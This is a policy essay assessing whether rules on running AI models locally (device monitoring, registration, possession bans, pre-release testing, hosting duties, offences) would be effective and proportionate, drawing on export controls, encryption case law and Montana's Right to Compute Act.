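A government might accept chips that run AI slowly. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated such a chip, using an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre processor. They restricted one of its caches, the small, fast stores that hold data close to the processor's circuits. When data from the cache took eight times as long to arrive, the chip generated text 80% more slowly but read prompts almost as fast. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% but hardly affected generation. The circuits added to restrict the cache would take up a negligible part of the chip.

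Ma and Forzani leave it to others to work out when the chip should slow down. They suggest that the chip could either classify a model's behaviour itself, which would require advances in understanding how models work, or obey a signed message from a trusted authority. An authority can't send a message to an offline computer, and it wouldn't know which computers to message.

A slower model might also still be fast enough for misuse. At 20 tokens a second, a laptop writes a 500-word answer in about half a minute. After an 80% cut, it would take almost three minutes, which wouldn't stop a fraudster who left it running overnight. Ma and Forzani are mainly worried about a powerful model that misbehaves, where slowing it down gives people time to investigate.

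In 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards with a limiter, which failed within about a year. A limiter on language models would probably be harder to design, because mining repeats a few well-known calculations, while language models vary and share their basic arithmetic with a lot of other software. Nvidia's failure is a reason to doubt plans that depend on a limiter, though it doesn't prove that every limiter would fail.

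### Export controls on gaming cards

American export controls already regulate where gaming cards go, but they don't cover what owners do with them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined these controls in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024). At the time, companies needed a licence to send high-end gaming cards to China, but the cards qualified for an exception because their makers hadn't designed or marketed them for data centres.

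IAPS found that Chinese organisations were probably already using American gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI work. The cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre processors and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. A well-funded buyer might collect hundreds of thousands or millions of them over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not to keep up with the most advanced models. Better policy and enforcement could reduce the number of cards by about two thirds.

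IAPS nevertheless advised the government to keep treating consumer and data-centre chips differently for now, because it is very hard to write a technical definition that chip designers can't get round. It recommended denying the exception to blacklisted buyers and to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. It also wanted chip companies to check their customers more carefully.

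Some of those checks have since reached American shops. In October 2026 the retailer Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers for photo ID, the place where they would install the card and a signed promise not to export it (Morales, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, 2026). The story came partly from a customer who had bought a ready-built PC and described the form on Reddit (TechSpot, *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*). The form follows federal guidance on preventing illegal exports, but the government doesn't appear to require it (TweakTown, *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID*, 2026).

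A shop that keeps such forms has a partial register of card owners. But the register would be out of date once an owner resold a card, and a buyer who keeps the promise can still run any model on the card. A register of gaming cards would also miss laptops with large unified memory, which can run models too big to fit in an RTX 5090's memory.

Newer federal measures mostly concern data centres. In November the Commerce Department issued interim rules to stop "foreign actors" from using advanced computing power based on American technology. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

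Congress has also considered a Chip Security Act. Its supporters say it covers data-centre processors and not gaming cards, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, though it could lead to compulsory anti-tamper features or throttling. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from Senator Banks' office, listed it among the measures expected in the Senate's annual defence bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, says its proposed checks would run separately from the chip's other work and couldn't disable the chip. Such a check could help catch a smuggler but wouldn't show which model the chip was running.

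Buyers get around even the controls on data-centre processors. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found restricted Nvidia processors being sold openly in China, and repair shops that salvaged parts from broken processors.

### Removing files from websites

Model weights are much easier to smuggle than chips, because copying a file takes almost no effort. If Hugging Face removes a model, neither people nor programs can download it from the site anymore. This stops many casual users but doesn't affect existing copies.

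If a million people download a model before the site removes it, and one in a thousand is willing to share it, 1,000 people could upload it to foreign websites or file-sharing networks. A website can block exact copies by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list of banned ones, but quantising the model or changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint. Looser comparisons would catch some altered copies, but they would be more expensive to run and produce more false matches.

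Removal therefore works best early. A site could prevent those million downloads by testing models before listing them, but it can't undo them by removing a model a month later. Removal also works better against an obscure model, such as one fine-tuned for hacking, than against a famous one that people have already copied widely.

App stores have more control over phones than over computers. Most people get their phone apps from Apple or Google, so removing the apps that run local models would deter many phone users from running them. On a laptop, people can download the software from its developers' website or build it from published source code.

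### Why controls on hosted models don't carry over

The controls that companies use on hosted models are much more developed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models, and found that 15 are based on technology already in commercial use. Providers already count each customer's tokens, identify account holders, filter answers, limit the number of requests and suspend accounts. Its rating of "currently deployable" means that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology, not that a complete system of regulation exists. The ratings are mostly Ansari's judgement. A second person checked seven of them and agreed with five.

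The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage because a model on a consumer's machine has "no shared monitoring substrate at all", meaning no common system through which a regulator could watch it.

Ansari also rated 13 of the 20 methods adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against one with the resources of a state. These figures apply only if a company controls the user's access to the model. At home, the user is also the operator and can switch off a filter or fine-tune the model. None of the methods was adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, largely because most of them need the operator's cooperation. A home user has far fewer resources than a state but doesn't have to cooperate either.

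Ansari considers banking the closest comparison. Governments can require checks on huge numbers of payments because the money passes through banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Running a model at home is more like paying in cash, with no intermediary to do the checks. Ansari suggests falling back on hardware controls here, but the earlier review of such controls found none ready for home computers.

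### What partial enforcement could achieve

A law can be useful even if many people break it. Police catch only some of the drivers who speed, but speed limits still slow traffic down. A ban on running a dangerous model could work similarly. Many people would obey it because it was the law, and others would give up once the model disappeared from the usual websites.

Slowing a model's spread can also help defenders. If removal delayed the wide use of a hacking model by a month, software companies could fix some of the flaws it would have found. Police who seize a suspect's computer after a crime could also look for the model and records of its use. Britain's ban on possessing tools for making child abuse images can work this way, without anyone monitoring every computer. Owners can make this harder by encrypting the drive or deleting the files.

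The effect would depend heavily on who the user was:

| User | Likely effect of a partly enforced ban |
| --- | --- |
| Curious person following simple instructions | Probably gives up |
| Ordinary company | Mostly complies, because staff could report it and it has money to lose |
| Small-time fraudster | May give up, find a copy or use another tool |
| Skilled person who already has the file | Little effect unless police investigate |
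| Organised criminals or a foreign state | Almost no effect |

Governments could combine several measures. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends this for controlling states' access to AI, on the grounds that people will get round any single control. If three independent measures each stopped half of the people who wanted a banned model, only one in eight would get it. But the measures wouldn't be independent, because someone who can find the file on a foreign website can probably also install another operating system. Those who still got the model would mostly be skilled and determined.

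Partial enforcement is more useful against harms that many people commit. If 10,000 fraudsters each stole $10,000 with a local model, stopping half of them would prevent $50 million in theft. Partial enforcement would help much less against a few people planning a mass killing, because they have the strongest reasons to get round the controls.

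## Whether rules on local inference would be proportionate

The second part of the proportionality test requires a rule to help achieve its aim, so weak enforcement counts against it. But a rule that only some people obey can still do enough good to justify its burden. Governments have six main options: monitoring on the device, registration of users or devices, a ban on possessing models above a capability threshold, testing before release, duties on websites that host models, and offences for harmful use or purpose-built tools.

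All six rules have a legitimate aim, which is to prevent mass killing, hacking or fraud. They differ in whether they would work, whether a less restrictive rule would be enough, and whether they are worth the burden. The answers depend partly on what small models can do. No public evidence shows that a model small enough to run on a laptop gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon, though few researchers have tested for this and the models are improving quickly.

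### Monitoring on the device

Suppose a government required every computer that runs a language model to have software that reads the conversations and reports anyone who seems to be planning mass harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, say 50 million people run models at home, 50 of them are planning mass harm, and the software detects 90% of those planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

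planners flagged = 50 × 0.9 = 45

other people flagged = 49,999,950 × 0.01 ≈ 500,000

The police would have to investigate about 11,000 innocent people for every planner they found, and they would still miss five planners. If each case took ten hours, the work would occupy about 2,800 officers for a year.

More accurate software would flag fewer innocent people, but with a false alarm rate of 0.1% it would still flag 50,000. For half of the flagged people to be real planners, the rate would have to be about one in a million. In 2021 Apple claimed an even lower rate for a plan to check photos on people's phones, before they uploaded them, against a list of known child abuse images. It dropped the plan the next year after privacy experts objected. Matching known images is also much easier than judging intentions, since a novelist, a worried parent and a terrorist may all ask how a poison works.

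The planners would also have the strongest reasons to avoid the software. If 40 of the 50 installed an operating system without it, the software would find 9 of the remaining 10 and still raise about 500,000 false alarms.

The investigations could still be proportionate if the planned crimes were severe enough. If each of the 45 planners had a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people, stopping them would save 45,000 lives on average. The police would investigate about 11 innocent people for each life saved, which many people would accept. If the 45 were instead fraudsters about to steal $10,000 each, the police would prevent $450,000 of theft, or 90 cents for each person they investigated.

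European courts have ruled against surveillance measures that affect everyone, including people not suspected of a crime. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence, and allows a state to interfere only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires limits on rights to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's communications, partly because it covered people with no connection to any crime. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate to require a messaging service to provide a means of decryption that would weaken security for all its users.

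In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own computer system. It allowed secret searches of computers only when facts pointed to a concrete danger to something as important as human life, and normally required a judge's approval. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police generally needed a warrant even to point a thermal camera at a house, and reading someone's conversations with a model would reveal far more than a thermal image.

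These rulings leave some room for emergencies. In 2020 the Court of Justice accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security, one that was real and either present or foreseeable, could order companies to keep everyone's communications data for a limited time. A government that knew of a published model able to help a novice start a pandemic might try to use that exception to justify monitoring software. The argument would be hard to make, because the ruling concerned records of who contacted whom, while this software would read the conversations themselves.

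Today, monitoring on the device fails the last three parts of the test. The people it is meant to find can avoid it, police can investigate particular suspects with a warrant instead, and the burden falls almost entirely on innocent people.

### Registering users or devices

A register is less intrusive than monitoring because officials learn who has a model or a suitable computer without learning what that person asks the model. It is also less useful because it can't block misuse, though it might deter some people and could give police a place to start after an attack.

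Registers work best for things that few people need and that sellers can recognise. The EU restricts sales to the public of some chemicals used in home-made explosives, such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide, and lets member states issue licences to people with a good reason to buy them. Most people never notice the rule. A register of computers able to run a language model would eventually cover nearly everyone who bought a new computer, and police would learn little from it.

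A register of users would be shorter but more sensitive, because it would include the journalists and patients who run models at home to avoid leaving a record with a company. In a close American precedent, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices thought that having to ask would deter people from reading it. Having to register before downloading a Chinese model might deter people in the same way.

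Cost matters too. As a second illustration with invented numbers, suppose registration costs $20 a year for each of 50 million users, or $1 billion in total. Local models create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe, and the register removes 10% of that risk. The rule breaks even when:

loss from the catastrophe = yearly cost ÷ (yearly risk × share of risk removed)

= $1 billion ÷ (0.001 × 0.1) = $10 trillion

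American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, a loss of $10 trillion is equivalent to a million deaths. The table shows the rule's expected yearly benefit for other losses and levels of effectiveness, for comparison with its $1 billion cost.

| Loss from the catastrophe | 1% of risk removed | 10% removed | 90% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
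| $10 billion | $100,000 | $1 million | $9 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $100 million | $900 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |

If the worst outcome is a $10 billion cyberattack, the rule isn't worth its cost, however effective it is. If the worst outcome is a pandemic that kills ten million people, even a rule that removes 1% of the risk breaks even. So people who worry about ransomware and people who worry about pandemics can reach opposite conclusions about the same rule without either group being mistaken.

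The calculation leaves out the loss of privacy, which would weaken the case for a register. It also depends on a one-in-a-thousand risk that nobody has measured. That figure should cover only the risk that local models add, so it should exclude attacks that someone could have carried out with a rented server. A 10% reduction in that risk would be optimistic, because a person planning mass murder is unlikely to register.

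Registration would therefore be disproportionate at present. It might help a little, but officials could get more protection from rules that affect far fewer people.

### Banning possession of dangerous models

A ban on possessing models above a capability threshold would not affect owners of weaker models, but owners can't tell whether a model is above the threshold. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires experts and dangerous information, and fine-tuning can move a model across the threshold without its owner realising. A fair ban would need a public list of the banned models and would apply only to people who knew they had one.

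In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state couldn't punish someone merely for having obscene films in his house. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed a ban on possessing child pornography, because making it harms children and the ban helps destroy the market for it. A general-purpose model isn't much like either, but the cases suggest that the government would have to show serious harm to third parties to justify banning people from having one, and that disapproving of what they read would not be enough.

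Britain already punishes possession of some dangerous information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to have a document likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, which can include journalism or academic research. The House of Lords ruled in 2009 that the offence covers only information that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as a bomb-making manual, and not everyday information such as a train timetable. A language model is harder to classify because the same file may hold as much bomb-making knowledge as a manual along with a great deal of everyday information. Courts would have to ask how much the model helps an attacker beyond what they could find elsewhere.

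A ban on running the laptop models that exist now would be disproportionate, because nobody has shown that they add enough danger to outweigh their lawful uses. A ban on a particular model could be proportionate if tests with its refusals removed showed that it gave novices substantial help with mass killing, and if its weights were already public, so that a rule on release would come too late. The ban would still need exemptions for people building defences. It would mainly stop casual users, but removing the model from a few hundred thousand computers would leave attackers fewer places to get it.

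### Testing models before release

Testing before release puts the burden on developers, who can still change the model or keep the weights private. Enforcing it doesn't require inspecting anyone's home. A regulator can also apply a capability threshold properly at this stage, because the developer has the staff and equipment to run the tests.

Mishcon de Reya thinks a rule like this is easier to justify in law than one that singles out open models. Regulators generally care how capable a product is and how likely it is to cause foreseeable harm, and whether a model has an open licence is weak evidence of either. The firm finds no precedent on whether a company that publishes weights would be negligent if someone later used them in a large attack. With a compulsory test, developers would at least know in advance what they had to check.

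Testing also compares well on cost. If 100 models a year each needed a $5 million test, the total would be $500 million, half the cost of the register in the illustration. If testing removed half of the one-in-a-thousand risk, the register would have less risk left to remove, and its break-even loss would double to $20 trillion. The third part of the proportionality test matters so much for home computers because a rule that looks worthwhile alone can stop being worthwhile once a less restrictive one is in place.

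Testing burdens small teams, so the exemption for less capable models has to work in practice, and a government could pay for tests of models from universities. Home users would also lose some models they would have liked. Testing is still proportionate if the threshold for requiring it is based on the risk of grave harm and the tests can detect that risk. Testing every model for its ability to write a persuasive email would be disproportionate, because nearly all models can do it and most of the harm is of a kind that police and banks can handle.

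In the United States, a developer could object that requiring developers to pass a test before publishing a model is censorship. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone may speak. The objection's success would depend on whether model weights count as speech, and the closest precedents are cases about encryption.

### The encryption precedent

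Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the American government classed most strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence like the one for exporting weapons. Officials feared that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide from American intelligence. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

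Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charging him. U.S. export rules did not restrict books, so supporters printed PGP's source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Software companies responded to the rules by selling weaker products abroad. The international versions of popular web browsers used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used some 250 university computers to find one in three and a half hours. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade encryption and then break it.

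Two academics challenged the rules in court. One was Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled 2–1 that the source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no prompt way to appeal. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

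Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. By then the government had largely relaxed those rules. It had moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the authorities.

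Protection for code has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that broke DVD copy protection. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it, not the ideas it expressed. The government can restrict speech on that basis if it has a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to.

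Free-speech protection is probably weaker for model weights than for source code. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, printed as text at two characters per byte, would fill about 10 million pages, and nobody could learn much by reading them. But researchers study weights and publish them to share results, and people use models to write and to find information. A court would probably treat a rule on dangerous abilities much as the judges in *Corley* treated the restriction on the DVD program. A testing law would be even easier to defend in court if it had clear criteria, a deadline for officials and a quick appeal, which the encryption rules lacked.

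As with encryption, people can copy a model in minutes, foreign developers will supply what American ones can't, and a badly designed rule mainly weakens the tools of people who obey it. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows their method, and they design systems that stay secure anyway. The firm Mishcon de Reya thinks computer security should treat capable AI the same way, by assuming that attackers have it.

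But encryption differs from AI in two ways. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from a textbook, so the government could never control the supply, whereas training a highly capable model still requires a data centre. Encryption also mainly protects its user, and officials worried about what it would hide, while a sufficiently dangerous model could help someone carry out an attack. The comparison is therefore much more persuasive against rules on weights that are already public than against rules on training and release.

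Nobel and colleagues note that past bans covered narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption and DVD-copying tools, and that no government came close to outlawing open-source software in general. They contrast this with some proposed AI licensing schemes, which would in practice end the open release of certain frontier models whatever people used them for. This difference is a good reason to tie a testing rule to particular dangerous abilities.

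### Duties on hosting sites

A duty on hosting sites can be light or very heavy. A light duty would require sites to remove models on an official list and to pass on what they know about where a model came from, as Ferrari proposes for catalogues. Large sites could comply cheaply. The duty would slow the spread of a dangerous model, and home users would barely notice the rule.

A strict rule would make hosting sites check every uploaded model for dangerous abilities. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by late 2025. Even a crude automated check, at $100 per model, would cost more than $200 million, and a site run by volunteers would have to close. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes a lighter approach to illegal content. Sites must act when someone reports it, but governments may not require them to monitor everything users post.

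The light version is proportionate if developers can appeal against a listing, because a mistaken removal could cut off thousands of users at once. The heavy version is disproportionate, because testing a few highly capable models before release would catch most of the danger with much less burden.

### Offences for harmful use and purpose-built tools

Laws against fraud, hacking and murder burden only people who commit crimes or try to. They are clearly proportionate for harms that are limited and that courts can punish. They do too little about mass killing, because punishment comes too late for the victims and may not deter the attacker. Laws against planning or attempting an attack help somewhat, since police can use them before anyone dies.

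Making it an offence to build or own tools designed for crime lets police act even earlier. Britain's ban on tools for making child abuse images is proportionate because the tools have almost no lawful use. Hacking tools are harder to ban because security testers need them. Countries that join the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) agree to punish people who make, sell or obtain such tools for use in a crime, but the treaty excludes authorised testing. A similar offence could cover someone who fine-tuned a small model to attack hospitals, but not a student whose coding agent happened to be good at finding security flaws. Prosecutors would have to prove what the owner intended, so some guilty people would go free, but that seems acceptable to avoid punishing innocent people.

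### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to put a strict proportionality test into law before anyone regulates home computers. Montana was the first state to do so, in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a rule that limits people's freedom to privately own or lawfully use computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. These resources include hardware, software and machine learning, so the law covers both a laptop and the model on it.

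A compelling interest has to be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act lists four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
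- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list isn't complete, so a state could argue that preventing a biological attack also qualifies. The legislature also softened one safety measure before passing the bill. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) describes the bill as requiring shutdowns of critical infrastructure that AI controls, but the Act as passed requires only the risk management policy.

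The Act gives a Montanan who runs a model at home less protection than its name suggests. It binds only state and local government, while the bills most likely to reach laptop owners, such as S. 5493 and Hawley's import ban, are federal. It is also an ordinary law, so a later legislature could pass a conflicting law. A constitutional amendment, like the one New Hampshire legislators proposed as CACR 6, would be harder to undo.

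The wording closely follows ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators. In May, Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) listed similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, but named only Montana's as signed. New Hampshire's HB 1124 did not become law. It passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026).

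A committee of Ohio's House approved an amended version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* in June 2026. The bill would explicitly protect "possession" of a computational resource, the protection that matters most for local models. But it would bind only state agencies and local governments, so the legislature could still ban a model.

So far, the disputes over Montana's law have concerned data centres. When a company proposed one on 5,000 acres at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to make such projects subject to a vote, and county officials didn't know whether they could regulate it (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). In November a company called CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula over zoning rules that block data centres, arguing that the rules are not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over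 data center restrictions*). A data centre can use a lot of water and power and annoy its neighbours, so the case against regulating one is quite different from the case against regulating a laptop.

Supporters such as the Center for Data Innovation, in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025), compare right-to-compute laws to protections for free speech and say that broad AI rules would raise costs and slow innovation. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes states overriding local governments, told Route Fifty that the right to compute should end where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate, such as protecting older people from scams. Montana's list of such reasons already includes fraud, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a government should have to prove. A high standard seems right for rules on private home computers,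 but for rules on a company about to publish a model, it could delay testing until the results no longer mattered.

### When waiting for proof is too late

The best objection to these verdicts is that they require evidence of danger, which may come too late. If a government waits for proof that small models can help to kill thousands of people, the proof might be an attack, and by then millions of people could have copies of the model that nobody can recall. A low probability of such a disaster can justify some action now, as the $100 trillion row in the table shows.

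The objection is right that governments shouldn't wait for an attack, but they can act early and still have evidence, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. Releasing the weights is the irreversible step. Searching homes afterwards doesn't undo it, because the police would have to find every copy, and anyone with a single copy can make more. A government worried about irreversible harm should therefore focus its effort before release, when one developer still decides whether the public gets the weights.

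Testing models before release would still leave gaps. A model could pass and become dangerous months later because someone found a better way to use it, so the threshold for passing has to be some way below the level of serious danger. A developer in a country without tests could also publish a dangerous model. Governments could prepare for that by drafting a possession ban that would take effect only if an independent body found that a specific public model met strict criteria. The ban would expire unless legislators renewed it. Before taking effect, it would not require installing anything in people's homes, unlike the surveillance system that Bostrom considers keeping in reserve. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help more, because it works regardless of which model an attacker used.

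### The six rules compared

The verdicts apply to laptop-sized models as of December 2026. The table omits the legitimate aim, which all six rules have.

| Rule | Would it help? | Is it the least restrictive effective means? | Is it worth the burden? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring on the device | Little, since planners can avoid it | No | No | Fails |
| Registering users or devices | Slightly, mostly after a crime | No | Only if it prevents an enormous loss | Fails |
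| Ban on possession above a capability threshold | Partly, against casual users | Only for a dangerous model already public | Not for today's laptop models | Fails now, could pass for a named model |
| Testing before release | Yes, if tests are good and most developers take part | Yes, for grave harms | Yes, with exemptions for weaker models | Passes |
| Duties on hosting sites | Partly, by slowing the spread | Yes, if limited to listed models | Yes, with a right of appeal | Light version passes |
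| Offences for harmful use or purpose-built tools | Yes for ordinary crime, less for mass killing | Yes | Yes, if prosecutors must prove purpose or intent | Passes |
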